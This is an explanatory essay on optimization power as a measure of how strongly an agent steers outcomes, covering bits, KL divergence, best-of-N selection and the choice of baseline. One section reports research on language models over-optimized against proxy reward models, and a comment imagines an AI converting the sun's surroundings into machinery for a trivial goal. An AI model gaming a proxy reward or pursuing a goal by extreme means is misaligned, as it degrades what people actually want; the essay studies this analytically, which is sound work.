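# Optimization power: how far an agent steers the future, and how much of the outcome is its doing

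## What it means to steer the future

Optimization power measures how strongly a person, a machine or any other process pushes the world toward outcomes that rank high in its preferences. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on artificial intelligence and co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposed it in a series of blog essays in 2008. He wanted a notion broad enough to cover a chess program, an engineer and natural selection, whose inner workings have very little in common. Other writers have since proposed rival measures. A further problem is working out how much an agent contributed when the world ends up in a state it prefers.

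### The ride to the airport

The idea starts from an example in Yudkowsky's *Belief in Intelligence* (2008), in which a friend who lives in a distant city drives a visitor to the airport there. The visitor doesn't know the streets and can't predict which way the friend will go at each intersection, let alone the whole sequence of turns. Yet he is confident that they will arrive, and he would be just as confident if the friend lived across town and had to make entirely different turns.

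The visitor can predict the end of the journey but not the middle, and he doesn't need to know where in the city they set out. He needs to know only that the friend wants him to make the flight, plans well enough to get there, and knows the city. Most predictions work differently. An astronomer predicts where the planets will be by starting from where they are now and computing forward step by step. Some problems allow a shortcut. A coin that starts heads up and turns over once a minute will show heads after a hundred minutes, because a hundred is even. But that shortcut also gives the coin's face at every minute in between, such as minute 37.

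Chess has the same structure. Suppose Garry Kasparov plays an ordinary grandmaster, and a weak player tries to guess each player's next move. The weak player can only guess the move that looks best to him, so he guesses the same way for both. His belief that Kasparov is the better player must therefore be a prediction that the game will end in a win for Kasparov, not a prediction of particular moves. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares still reason like this in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, with the chess engine Stockfish in place of Kasparov, according to AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025).

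We can define optimization by where the future ends up, because the steps that lead there vary too much. When a friend drives to the airport, the turns depend on the traffic, the roadworks and the friend's address, but the destination is the same. A definition based on steps would have to change for every starting address, and again for every kind of optimizer.

Readers of the essay objected that a pinball also bounces unpredictably and ends up in a predictable place, the hole at the bottom of the table, yet gravity is not intelligent. Other readers replied that the pinball prediction does depend on knowing how the ball moves at each step. At almost every point the ball tends to move down, and if someone raised the hole, the ball would not find a way up to it. The friend, by contrast, will drive away from the airport for a while if roadworks block the direct route. Another reader found nothing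 odd in the airport case, since you can predict the temperature of a room with a thermostat set to 20°C without predicting when the heating will come on. This seems right, but it extends the idea more than it undermines it, because a thermostat does steer, though weakly and over a single variable.

Entropy shows that steering the future requires an end that is narrow as well as predictable. Anyone can predict that gas released into a room will spread out. But the spread-out states make up nearly all the states the gas could be in, so, as one commenter pointed out, someone who predicts this has claimed almost nothing.

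Predictability also depends on who is predicting. A neighbour who knew the friend's habits might predict every turn correctly, but the friend would be steering just as much. Yudkowsky acknowledges this in *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008), where he says that a sufficiently powerful mind could model a human brain like moving parts in a machine, without ever needing to mention goals. The visitor's ignorance makes the steering easy to notice, but the definition of steering can't depend on what an observer knows.

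### The definition

In *Free to Optimize* (2009), Yudkowsky calls optimization "the ability to squeeze the future into regions high in your preference ordering". On this account, an agent steers the future when it brings about an outcome it prefers to the one that would otherwise have happened.

Yudkowsky's *Optimization* (2008) uses a Toyota Corolla to illustrate how optimization squeezes the future into a small set of possibilities. The car contains roughly 10²⁹ atoms, and almost none of the ways to arrange that many atoms would produce a vehicle of any kind. Even shuffling only the air conditioner's parts would nearly always make the car worse. The Corolla is optimized even though it isn't the best possible arrangement, since a tiny fraction of designs would be faster, safer or cheaper to run. Optimization also doesn't require good preferences, so a process can steer very effectively into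 outcomes that everybody else would rank last.

Yudkowsky and Soares give a closely related account of intelligence. Reason's *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You*, a hostile review of their book, quotes them as defining it by "the work of predicting the world, and the work of steering the world." The book's online supplement, *More on Intelligence as Prediction and Steering*, separates the two because excellent predictors with the same information will tend to agree, since reality settles whether a prediction was good, while excellent steerers need not agree on where to go. *Book Review*, which is more sympathetic, quotes the book's example of a car that ends up at the supermarket, which is a success if the driver wanted groceries and a failure if he was trying to reach an emergency room. Systems with the same goal can also differ in how well they steer. *Steering systems* gives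 the example of Stockfish at levels 1 and 9, which both steer toward winning, though level 9 is much better at it.

The review in Reason argues that the book's definition of intelligence merges understanding with acting. An economist can understand a market without directing it, and Google Maps can forecast a commute without clearing the traffic. The supplement partly answers this by pointing out that good prediction often takes steering, since someone has to design the experiment and find stronger magnets when the first ones prove too weak. The review counters that a weather model able to run experiments would still not control the weather. That seems a fair point about the word "intelligence", but it doesn't affect the definition of optimization, which concerns only steering.

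*Book Review* raises a different objection, that people mostly follow habits and let things play out rather than steer. An outcome-based definition can accommodate this fairly easily because it doesn't require deliberation. The review also observes that people often steer best by setting up a routine that tends toward what they want and then leaving it to run.

The economist Robin Hanson asked Yudkowsky what separates intelligence from wealth and political power, which also let people achieve unlikely goals. Yudkowsky replied that he did not equate intelligence with raw optimization power. In *Optimization* he had suggested dividing that power by the resources spent, which makes intelligence *efficient* optimization. Optimization power includes whatever money and position contribute, so a visitor who can hire a helicopter has more of it than one who can't, however clever the second visitor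 is.

Hanson also worried that any behaviour might count as optimizing *some* preferences. If someone flips a coin thirty times, one can imagine a mind that wanted exactly the string that came up. Yudkowsky answers that a claim about preferences should let an observer predict events in advance, or describe them in a shorter message than would otherwise be possible. A preference for one particular string, read off after the flips, takes as long to state as the string itself, so it doesn't shorten the description. "He wants to get to the airport" does, because it is brief and applies to many different routes.

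### Outcomes, preferences and utilities

Suppose the city has eight districts, and all that matters is which one the visitor is in an hour from now. Those eight possibilities form the *outcome space*, the set of ways the world, or the part under study, could turn out. The analyst has to choose what goes into this space, and would need a larger one if the visitor's luggage also mattered.

A *preference ordering* ranks outcomes from worse to better without saying by how much. The visitor might put the airport district first, the district with the express train to the airport second, and the other six tied for last. An ordering can have ties but not cycles. In *Optimization*, Yudkowsky mentions gene variants A, B and C such that A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. A population can go through that cycle forever without making overall progress on any ranking.

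A driver can choose between certain outcomes using only a ranking of them, but he needs more than a ranking when he has to gamble. Suppose the motorway usually gets him to his booked flight but sometimes jams so badly that he doesn't fly at all that day, while the slow road gets him to a later flight for sure. Whether the motorway is worth the risk depends on how much worse the later flight is than the booked one, which a ranking doesn't include. A *utility function* adds this information by assigning a number to each outcome. The agent then chooses the gamble with the highest expected utility, which is the average of these numbers weighted by the outcomes' probabilities.

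Suppose the visitor finds the later flight exactly as attractive as an 80% chance of the booked flight and a 20% chance of no flight. If the booked flight has a utility of 1 and no flight has a utility of 0, the later flight has a utility of 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.8. The values 1 and 0 are arbitrary. With 60 for the booked flight and 10 for no flight, the later flight gets 0.8 × 60 + 0.2 × 10 = 50, and the visitor makes the same choice in every gamble as before. In general, if u is a utility function for some agent, so is a·u + b, for any positive number a and any number b. Celsius and Fahrenheit are related in the same way, since they measure the same temperatures with different zero points and degree sizes.

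The standard result behind this is the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem. The supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* states roughly that anything that pursues some outcomes over others either does so inefficiently, for instance by paying money for nothing, or is well described by a set of probabilistic beliefs and a utility function. We infer the utilities from choices between gambles, which cannot determine where zero lies or how large a unit is. So it is meaningless to say that the booked flight is 1.25 times as good as the later one, because on the other scale the ratio is 1.2. Comparisons of differences are still meaningful, since on both scales the later flight lies 80% of the way up from no flight to the booked one.

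### Probabilities, bits and divergence

A *probability distribution* gives each outcome a number between 0 and 1, with the numbers adding up to 1. If the visitor knew only that his car would wander at random for an hour, he might give each of the eight districts 1/8. This is a *baseline*, a distribution that describes what to expect without the optimization in question. If the friend were driving, he might instead give the airport district 9/10 and each of the other seven 1/70.

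A *bit* is one halving of probability. Getting from 1 to 1/8 takes three halvings, so an event of probability 1/8 carries 3 bits, and a one-in-a-million event carries about 20. In general, an event of probability p carries log₂(1/p) bits. Optimization power, in its original form, is how improbable, in bits, an outcome at least as preferred as the one achieved would be under the baseline, so arriving at the airport counts for 3 bits here. Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) instead uses the phrase to mean the design effort that goes into improving a system.

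The *KL divergence*, named after Solomon Kullback and Richard Leibler, measures how far one whole distribution lies from another:

D(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) · log₂( P(x) / Q(x) )

For each outcome x, one takes the ratio of the probability under P to the probability under Q, converts it into bits, and then averages over all outcomes with the weights that P supplies. Let P be the visitor's distribution with the friend driving and Q the baseline. The airport contributes 0.9 × log₂(7.2), or about 2.56 bits, and the other seven districts together contribute 0.1 × log₂(8/70), or about −0.31, which makes 2.25 bits in all. With P and Q the other way round, the answer is about 2.38. The order matters, and sometimes it matters a great deal. If the friend were certain to reach the airport, D(P‖Q) would be exactly 3 bits and D(Q‖P) would be infinite, because the baseline leaves some chance of ending up in districts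 that the friend's driving rules out. (With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, about 1.44 bits.)

KL divergence does not depend on the agent's preferences. A driver who took the visitor to the same wrong district nine times out of ten, and split the remaining trips equally among the other districts, would also score 2.25 bits.

### Three questions about control

Most people would say that the friend controlled where the visitor ended up. They might mean that he hit a small target, the one district out of eight that he was aiming for. They might mean that he had a wide choice, because he could have driven to any of the eight. Or they might mean that the arrival was his doing, because without him the visitor would have missed the flight.

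One of these claims can be true when another is false. The driver of an airport train delivers the visitor as reliably as the friend does, so the target is just as small against the same baseline, but the rails leave him little choice beyond going or stopping. A friend who picks a district by rolling an eight-sided die can go to any of the eight, but he reaches the airport one time in eight, no more often than the wandering car would. If the visitor had a taxi waiting in case the friend didn't turn up, the friend would still be aiming at the airport and could still go elsewhere, but the visitor would arrive either way. And if a stranger steps into the road and makes the friend brake, which happens to save the car from a collision at the next junction, the arrival depends on the stranger, who was not steering anyone to the airport.

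Each question also requires different information. Judging the size of the target requires a preference ordering and a baseline. Counting the outcomes within the driver's reach requires a list of his possible actions and what each would lead to, but not his preferences. Deciding whether the arrival was his doing requires a claim about what would have happened had he acted differently. Such claims are much harder to assess when one agent anticipates another, as in *Free to Optimize*, where an AI forecasts what a person will earn and gives them exactly enough to bring the total to a million dollars.

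## Measuring optimization power in bits

Yudkowsky's 2008 measure extends the calculation that gave the airport trip 3 bits to any outcome space with a preference ordering and a baseline.

### From a ranking to a number

First rank the outcomes. Then take the outcome that the agent achieved, and add up the baseline probabilities of that outcome and of every other outcome that ranks at least as high. Optimization power is minus the base-2 logarithm of this total:

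OP(x) = −log₂ Σ P(y), where the sum runs over every outcome y at least as preferred as x

Here x is the outcome achieved and P is the baseline. If all outcomes are equally likely, the total is the fraction of outcomes at least as good as x. If the outcomes form a continuous range, an integral replaces the sum.

Stuart Armstrong, who writes on AI safety, illustrates the measure with eight equally likely states. If an agent brings about the best state, only 1/8 of the states are at least as good as the outcome, so the agent's power is 3 bits. The second best state gives 2 bits because 1/4 of the states are at least as good, and the fourth best gives 1 bit because half are. The worst state gives 0 bits because all the states are at least as good. These scores would stay the same if the best state were a thousand times more valuable than the second best, because the formula uses only the ranking.

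The logarithm keeps the numbers manageable. In *Measuring Optimization Power*, Yudkowsky points out that randomly shuffling a book's letters would take far more than a trillion attempts to produce a play as good as Shakespeare's.

He also compares the measure with entropy. Suppose a switch determines whether the world is saved or destroyed, and it is equally likely to be in either position. Forcing it to "saved" counts as 1 bit of optimization. The second law of thermodynamics requires the switch's lost entropy to go somewhere, perhaps into a photon of waste heat, but nobody cares what state the photon is in. So an agent can reduce disorder in the things it cares about without reducing total physical entropy.

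An action can lead to several outcomes. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023), a review of proposed measures, defines the power of an action as the average power of its possible outcomes, weighted by how likely the action makes them:

OP(a) = Σ Pₐ(x) · OP(x)

The friend reaches the airport district nine times out of ten and each of the other seven districts one time in 70. The airport is worth 3 bits, the district with the express train 2 bits, and the six districts tied for last place 0 bits. His driving has an expected power of 0.9 × 3 + (1/70) × 2, or about 2.73 bits. A driver who favours one of the bottom six districts just as strongly has an expected power of only about 0.07 bits. Expected power thus distinguishes steering toward a goal from steering away from it, whereas KL divergence is 2.25 bits for both drivers.

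Optimization powers add when an agent hits independent targets. If it reaches the best quarter of outcomes in one process (2 bits) and the best eighth in another (3 bits), the chance of doing at least that well in both is 1/4 × 1/8 = 1/32, which is 5 bits. This assumes that a combined result counts as equally good only if it is at least as good in both processes. If the agent is willing to trade one off against the other, more combinations count and the total can be lower. Suppose one process has four equally likely outcomes, scored 0 to 3, and the other has eight, scored 0 to 7. Reaching the second-best outcome is worth 1 bit in the first process and 2 bits in the second. But if only the sum of the scores matters, six of the 32 combinations add up to at least 8, the agent's total, so the joint result is worth about 2.4 bits instead of 3.

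### Surprise as evidence of an optimizer

Yudkowsky interprets the number as a measure of how surprising a result this good would be to someone who assumed that no optimizer was at work. Highly optimized outcomes are then strong evidence of an optimizer, because they would hardly ever happen without one.

A commenter on the essay objected that this repeats the fallacy behind p-values. A p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the observed one, assuming only chance is at work. Optimization power is the same kind of quantity, on a logarithmic scale. But to judge whether an optimizer is present, we need a *likelihood ratio*, which is the probability of the observed outcome if there is an optimizer, divided by its probability if there isn't. Suppose we know that any optimizer in the area would achieve at least 100 bits, and we observe a 10-bit outcome. Chance produces an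 outcome that good only once in 1,024 tries, but we can still conclude that no optimizer was involved, because an optimizer would have done far better.

The commenter granted that the measure would work as evidence if an optimizer were equally likely to achieve any number of bits, because each additional bit would then double the odds that an optimizer is present. But this assumption is strong and often false, since a chess master, for example, is very unlikely to play only slightly better than chance. The objection seems right to me about evidence, but the measure still shows how small a target the agent hit.

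Readers of *Towards Measures of Optimisation* also worried that knowledge could seem to make an algorithm less of an optimizer, since a programmer who knows exactly where the algorithm will end up won't be surprised by the result. Another reader replied that the measure is how surprising the result would be on the assumption that there is no optimizer, whatever the programmer believes. This answers the worry about the programmer's knowledge, but the measurement still depends on a baseline, and the readers disagreed about whether a baseline describes the world or only somebody's beliefs about it.

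### The best of N random options

In *How to measure optimisation power* (2012), Armstrong asks what it means to say, as people often do, that a one-in-a-million outcome would take a million random tries to match. A million tries will include at least one outcome that good only about 63% of the time, so it is more precise to ask how much optimization power an agent gets, on average, by drawing N options at random from the baseline and keeping the best.

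For any option, let u be the baseline probability of drawing something at least as good. If outcomes are continuous and there are no ties, the u of a random draw is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1, because a tenth of all draws are in the top tenth, and so on. The best of N draws is the one with the smallest u, and its optimization power is −log₂ u bits.

We can find the average with the help of light bulbs. The quantity −ln u varies from draw to draw in the same way as the lifetime of a bulb that never ages, fails at random and lasts one year on average. The best of N draws corresponds to the last of N bulbs to fail. With N bulbs burning, the first failure takes 1/N of a year on average, the next takes another 1/(N−1), and the last bulb left lasts one more year. Dividing by ln 2 to convert into bits, the expected power is

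(1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/N) / ln 2

For N = 1,000 this is about 10.8 bits. Once N is large, doubling the number of draws adds one bit.

A single random draw averages 1.44 bits by this formula, although nobody has selected anything. The power of an outcome can't be negative, so unlucky draws never cancel out the lucky ones. With Armstrong's eight states, one random draw likewise averages about 1.09 bits. We should therefore compare an agent's average score with the average from chance alone, not with zero.

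KL divergence doesn't have this problem. Keeping the best of N makes an option N(1−u)^(N−1) times as likely as it was under the baseline. For the very best options, with u close to 0, this is almost N, since the agent has N chances to draw them. Averaging the logarithm of the ratio over the options that the agent ends up with gives a KL divergence of

ln N − (N−1)/N nats

| N | Expected optimization power (bits) | KL divergence from the baseline (bits) |
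|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.44 | 0 |
| 10 | 4.23 | 2.02 |
| 100 | 7.48 | 5.22 |
| 1,000 | 10.80 | 8.52 |
| 60,000 | 16.71 | 14.43 |

The ratio N(1−u)^(N−1) is also the likelihood ratio that the commenter wanted. For a 10-bit outcome, u is 1/1,024, and the ratio favours selection of the best of 1,000 draws over a single random draw by about 377 to 1. If the suspected selector had a million draws, the same outcome is overwhelming evidence against selection, because the best of a million would almost certainly have been better. KL divergence is the average logarithm of this ratio when selection is taking place.

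The KL formula is exact only when there are no ties. *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (2025) and *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (2026) both state it as an upper bound. For example, the best of 1,000 draws from Armstrong's eight states is almost always the top state, so the true divergence is 3 bits, the maximum possible, while the formula gives 8.5.

### KL divergence as a gauge for language models

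Developers of language models use best-of-N selection. A language model assigns a probability to every possible response to a prompt. To improve the responses, developers ask people which of two responses they prefer, and train a second model, the *reward model*, to predict their choices. They can then draw N responses and keep the one with the highest score from the reward model, or use reinforcement learning to adjust the language model so that high-scoring responses become more common. Either way, the original model is the baseline, and KL divergence measures how far the optimization has moved the distribution of responses away from it.

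*Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) calls the permitted divergence an "information budget". For a given budget, the highest average reward comes from multiplying each response's original probability by exp(r/λ) and then rescaling the probabilities to sum to 1. Here r is the response's reward and λ sets the strength of the optimization. If rewards are bounded and some further technical conditions hold, best-of-N selection comes close to this optimum.

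However, a reward model only approximates what people want, and optimizing hard against it can eventually make the responses worse. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured when this happens. Collecting enough human judgements was too expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the "gold" standard instead. They had it label 100,000 pairs of responses and used its labels to train smaller proxy reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimized a language model against a proxy and tracked how the gold model scored its responses.

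With d for the square root of the KL divergence, the gold score followed these curves:

Best-of-N: R(d) = d(α − βd)

Reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

The constants α and β depend on the proxy, and β is smaller for larger proxies. The best-of-N curve peaks at d = α/2β and returns to zero at twice that distance, where the KL divergence is four times as large. Gao and his colleagues guessed the curve's shape from data up to N = 1,000 (about 6 nats), and it held when they tested it up to N = 60,000 (about 10 nats).

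They also considered why some of the optimization fails to raise the gold score. If the proxy score equals the gold score plus independent noise, and both are normally distributed with equal variance, half of any gain in the proxy score will be noise. But the gold score would still keep rising, only more slowly than the proxy score, so this noise can't explain the decline. They attribute the decline mainly to responses unlike any in the proxy's training data.

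KL divergence worked well for predicting the effect of more optimization by the same method, but reinforcement learning used far more KL than best-of-N for a similar effect. Gao and colleagues therefore concluded that KL should not be used to compare the amount of optimization between algorithms. A model can change its responses in ways that don't affect the reward, which adds KL without optimizing anything, and a small, well-chosen change can have a large effect while adding very little KL. When the researchers measured progress by the proxy score instead, the two methods looked much more alike.

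The curves have held up in later work. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fitted the reinforcement-learning curve to newer methods that train a language model directly on people's comparisons, without a separate reward model. With GPT-4's judgements as the gold score, the curve had half the error of a quadratic curve in KL. Researchers also still plot reward against KL to compare algorithms, as in *KL-Regularised Q-Learning* (2025), where two reinforcement-learning algorithms performed almost identically. This use seems reasonable, because the plot shows how much reward each algorithm gets for a given departure from the baseline, without assuming that equal KL means equal optimization.

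But the same KL can have different effects even with the same method. In *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025), models with 1 billion and 6.9 billion parameters drifted steadily from their baselines without immediately collapsing, while a 2.8-billion-parameter model from the same family overoptimized severely at similar KL. A KL limit that is safe for one model may therefore be unsafe for another.

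How much KL is useful also depends on how much the developers know about people's preferences. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, treat each response's true reward as a draw from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. They prove that the average gain over the baseline can be no greater than

σ √( 2 · min{ K, ln(1 + 2pM) } )

K is the KL budget in nats, M is the number of comparisons in the training data, and p is the fraction of responses that are relevant to a given prompt. The minimum means that the gain is limited by whichever is scarcer, budget or data. Because the data enter through a logarithm, doubling the number of comparisons supports only about one more bit of KL. Optimization beyond the KL that the data support still changes the responses, but the data provide no information about which changes are improvements.

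Aouad and colleagues tested the resulting scaling law with a gold model of 70 billion parameters, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, and up to 300,000 comparisons. The law explained 97% to 99% of the variation for both best-of-N and a method that tilts the model's probabilities directly.

*Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) argues that if the proxy is wrong, limiting KL only means optimizing the wrong thing within a smaller region, and that it would be better to correct the proxy. It adds that some large-scale training already succeeds without a KL penalty.

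*Goodhart in the Planner* (2026) cites a result by Huang and colleagues that penalizing the χ² divergence gives guarantees that penalizing the KL divergence cannot. The χ² divergence averages the probability ratio itself, while KL averages its logarithm, so χ² is far more sensitive to rare, extreme changes. If optimization raises a response's probability from one in a trillion to 1%, this adds only a third of a bit to the KL divergence but a hundred million to the χ² divergence. A model can therefore have a modest KL divergence and still sometimes produce responses that the original model would almost never give.

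### Search cost, efficiency and effort

Optimization power doesn't depend on how the agent found the outcome. Two people who open the same combination lock get the same score, even if one knew the combination and the other spent a week trying numbers. Yudkowsky meant his notion of "efficient" optimization, power divided by resources used, to capture this difference.

He soon conceded that division was naive. In *Economic Definition of Intelligence* (2008), he imagines one mind that gets 40 bits from a trillion operations and another that gets 80 bits from two trillion. Both get 40 bits per trillion operations, but he thinks the second is probably much better designed. A comparison with random search supports this. Getting 40 bits takes about 2⁴⁰ random guesses, or roughly a trillion, so if each guess takes one operation, the first mind has done no better than guessing. Two trillion guesses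 would get only about 41 bits, so the second mind is nearly 40 bits ahead of random search.

Hanson suggested that economists' production functions, which describe how output changes with each input, could do better than division. Yudkowsky replied that they work best when inputs and outputs come in interchangeable units, and that much of what a mind uses and produces doesn't. If someone writes a unique essay from a thousand unique memories, it is unclear how much of a resource he has used. Yudkowsky still wanted to allow for resources, so that natural selection would not look as intelligent as human engineers. He thinks engineers would produce vastly better designs than biology if they had 3.85 billion years and 10⁴⁴ experiments. But he accepted that he might have to settle for a partial ordering, in which one mind ranks above another if it does better with the same resources.

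Solving a difficult problem can also be worth fewer bits than solving an easy one. One commenter compared two tasks that each require a string of ten million bits. In the first, every bit must match its neighbours, so only two strings qualify, all ones and all zeros, and success is worth 9,999,999 bits. In the second, the string must play as a pleasant song when read as an MP3 file. Composing a song is harder than writing the few lines of code that solve the first task, but many more strings qualify, so success is worth fewer bits.

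Yudkowsky replied that the first task seems easy only because we see at once the short program that solves it. It would be the harder task for someone who had to guess whole strings and learned only whether each guess was right. Another commenter pointed out that the second task loses this advantage if the tester reports how *close* each guess is, because a string of identical bits is then easy to build piece by piece. Difficulty therefore depends on the search method and the feedback it gets, and the formula includes neither.

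A reader of *Measuring Optimization Power* later called this the difference between power and effort. Power is the effect minds have on the world, as seen by an observer who doesn't care how they search, while effort depends on the particular searcher. It can also depend on whose effort we count. The programmers of Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat Kasparov, made a single large effort, but the machine had to search for good moves again in every game.

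A commenter on *Optimization* raised the most direct objection about resources. If we ignore time and the number of evaluations, the best algorithm is usually exhaustive search, which needs no cleverness to get the top score because it tries every option and keeps the best.

In the discussion of *How to measure optimisation power*, Armstrong replied that the measure does count time and resources, because it scores the outcome achieved. If somebody is going to smash an AI in a year, and it spends that year on a search it can't finish, it achieves nothing and scores zero. The objector answered that ten minutes of exhaustive search would then score differently from ten years of it. Armstrong accepted this. The score belongs to a particular system, including its code, hardware and power supply, rather than to an algorithm alone. The objector agreed that his original objection was largely ineffectual,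 but still thought the resource limits had to be stated somewhere.

Armstrong's figure of zero is right only if the machine does nothing until its search is complete. Suppose there are 2⁸⁰ equally likely plans, all of different quality, and the machine checks a million of them per second in random order. A complete search would take about 38 billion years and score 80 bits. If the machine instead carries out the best plan it has found after one year, that plan is the best of about 32 trillion randomly chosen plans, and its expected score is about 46 bits.

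## Choosing the baseline: what would have happened without optimization

The best of 2⁸⁰ plans counts as 80 bits of optimization only because all the plans are equally likely under the baseline. If a thousand useless plans are added for every plan already on the list, the best one counts as about 90 bits, though the plan itself hasn't changed.

### One zero, two scores

Tim Tyler, a frequent commenter on early discussions of the measure, objected that it mostly reflects the size of the list. He compared finding the smallest prime between a million and a billion with finding the smallest prime between a million and a trillion. The same search finds the same answer, 1,000,003, in both cases. But if every whole number in the range is equally likely, that answer scores about 30 bits in the first problem and 40 in the second.

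Armstrong illustrates the objection with a printer. An agent must print a whole number, zero or greater, and prefers smaller numbers. It prints 0, which takes no cleverness. If the printer has room for ten digits, it can print 10¹⁰ different numbers, and printing 0 scores log₂ 10¹⁰, or about 33 bits. If it has room for twenty digits, printing 0 scores about 66 bits. The score is higher because there are more ways the result could have been worse.

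This affects comparisons between agents less than it affects their scores. A clumsier agent that prints 999 has hit a target of 1,000 numbers, so it scores about 23 bits on the small printer and 56 on the large one. It trails the first agent by 10 bits on both. The large printer's extra outcomes don't change this gap because they are all worse than either result and don't alter the relative probabilities of the better outcomes.

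A commenter on *Measuring Optimization Power* added that many search spaces have no natural limit. Someone who wants the shortest program that prints the human genome could count all programs of up to one gigabyte or all programs of up to ten. The search starts with the short programs either way, so the larger limit adds about 72 billion bits to the score without adding any work. With no limit, counting stops giving useful scores. If a printer could print numbers of any length, an agent that wanted small numbers would score infinitely many bits for printing 0, while an agent that wanted large numbers would score zero for printing a trillion, because almost every number is larger.

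The score can also be absurdly low. Another commenter imagined an AI that only wants a coin not to come up heads on its next flip. It vaporizes the coin, then builds a shell of machinery around the sun to power an endless check that the coin is gone. The coin already had an even chance of not landing heads, so all this scores only 1 bit.

These scores could be correct. If random electrical noise set every digit whenever the agent was absent, 0 would be far rarer on the twenty-digit machine. But the example doesn't specify what the printer would do without the agent. It might print nothing, or it might print 0 by default, in which case the agent has achieved nothing.

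### Worlds with the agent and worlds without it

Armstrong found a deeper problem in his own example of eight equally likely states. Suppose the agent brings about the second-best state. Calling the eight states equally likely can only mean that they would have been without the agent, because with the agent present the other seven don't happen. But a final state of the world includes everything in it, even whether the agent exists, so there are really sixteen states. The eight without the agent are equally likely, and seven of the eight with the agent are impossible.

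The calculation equates each state that contains the agent with one that doesn't. Armstrong asks what could justify this. The two worlds are supposed to be alike "apart from" the agent, but an agent can have enormous effects, and it would never have allowed some of the worlds that contain it. He concludes that we need some *coarse-graining*, a description that omits enough detail for the two worlds to count as the same. For example, "the room is tidy" describes both a tidy room with a cleaning robot parked in the corner and a tidy room without one.

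The agent's preferences can solve part of this problem. If the robot cares only about the room, it is indifferent between the two tidy rooms, and the formula needs only a ranking that covers both. This fails when the agent cares about itself. An agent that preferred every world containing it to every world without it would score infinitely many bits just by existing, because no baseline world is that good.

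*Robust Constraint*, a set of working notes on optimization, describes the same difficulty as a choice about whether the system under study includes the agent. If it does, a forecast of the system already takes the agent's effects into account. If it doesn't, we need something like the *do-operator* from the theory of causation, which describes what follows when an outside intervention sets a variable to some value, rather than what usually accompanies that value.

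The choice of intervention is not obvious. In *Mathematical Measures of Optimization Power* (2012), Alex Altair, a researcher on the theory of agents, asked whether "in the absence of" an optimizer means that its matter is gone, that it is there but not acting, or that it never existed. In the example of the ride to the airport, each reading gives a different baseline. If the friend vanishes from the driver's seat, the car crashes. If he sits in his parked car and does nothing, the visitor waits at the kerb. If he never existed, the visitor probably booked a taxi. Altair thought the question was easier for an AI in a sealed box than for evolution or a forest fire, which have no obvious boundaries.

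### Forgetting that the driver is competent

The visitor can't use his own beliefs as the baseline because, as Abram Demski explains in *Meaning and Agency* (2023), they already take the friend's competence into account. If the visitor gives arrival a probability of 9/10, the friend scores log₂(10/9), or about 0.15 bits, for getting him there, and a driver he trusted more would score even less.

To get back to 3 bits, he has to imagine the car turning at random, setting aside his belief in the friend's competence while keeping everything else he believes about the streets and the traffic. Demski calls this baseline artificial. He says it is clear how to construct it in many cases, but not in general. He suspects that a program for doing so would need an "agency detector", because it would have to draw a boundary around the agent before it could remove the information about it. We could then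 use the measure to test whether a suspected agent is really one, but not to find agents in the first place.

A commenter found the operation less strange. Someone who climbs a hill expecting forest and sees a grid of suburban houses can use his honest expectations as the baseline, because they included no builders. Someone judging a friend's competence can imagine what a typical person would have done in the friend's position. Demski agreed that people can do this, but doubted that there was a satisfying mathematical version that didn't already rely on some way to detect agents.

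His own proposal keeps the honest beliefs and drops the comparison with a world without the agent. Alice *endorses* Bob's choices, relative to some goal, if she would copy them on learning what they were, supposing that she had that goal herself:

C(A | "Bob chose a") = a

Here A is the set of options, and C is the choice Alice would make from it given what is written after the bar. The visitor endorses the friend's turns in this sense, because if he were driving and learned that the friend would go left, he would go left too.

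Endorsement is either yes or no, so it doesn't give a number of bits. Demski suggests ranking agents by asking whose choice Alice would follow if she knew the choices of several. He expected this ranking to be consistent but hadn't checked, and a commenter found a counterexample. In it, three advisers make claims about a hidden coin. Yves is wrong a quarter of the time and Zoe one time in a hundred. Xavier says "tails" exactly when Zoe is wrong, and "heads" otherwise. Alice follows Yves over Xavier, because Xavier's answer alone tells her nothing about the coin, and she follows Zoe over Yves. But she doesn't always follow Zoe over Xavier, because whenever Xavier says "tails" she should do the opposite of what Zoe advises.

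Another commenter objected that Alice would never endorse the moves of a chess player weaker than herself, even though weak players are trying to win. Demski answered a similar worry about children by saying that Alice can judge from a more limited point of view, with less time, memory or data. This seems to work, but someone then has to choose how limited that point of view should be, which is much like choosing a baseline.

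### Counting states, or asking an observer

The simplest baseline gives every state the same probability. This is correct for a fair die or a well-shuffled deck, but in other cases the result depends on how the analyst divides up the possibilities. If the analyst splits the six districts the visitor doesn't care about into sixty neighbourhoods, there are 62 places to end up instead of eight, and reaching the airport counts as about 6 bits of optimization instead of 3.

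Continuous quantities have no natural division into equally likely outcomes. Suppose a driver wants to cover 60 kilometres quickly, at a steady speed between 30 and 60 km/h. He drives at 45 km/h and takes an hour and twenty minutes. If all speeds in the range are equally likely, half of them are at least this fast, so he scores 1 bit. But we could just as well treat all journey times between one and two hours as equally likely. Only a third of those are this short, so the same drive scores 1.6 bits.

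Equal counting also gives agents credit for things that would have happened anyway. One commenter on *Towards Measures of Optimisation* imagined a set of outcomes in which the laws of physics either continue to hold or break in one of a vast number of ways. If there are a million ways for them to break, an agent that prefers the current laws scores about 20 bits without doing anything.

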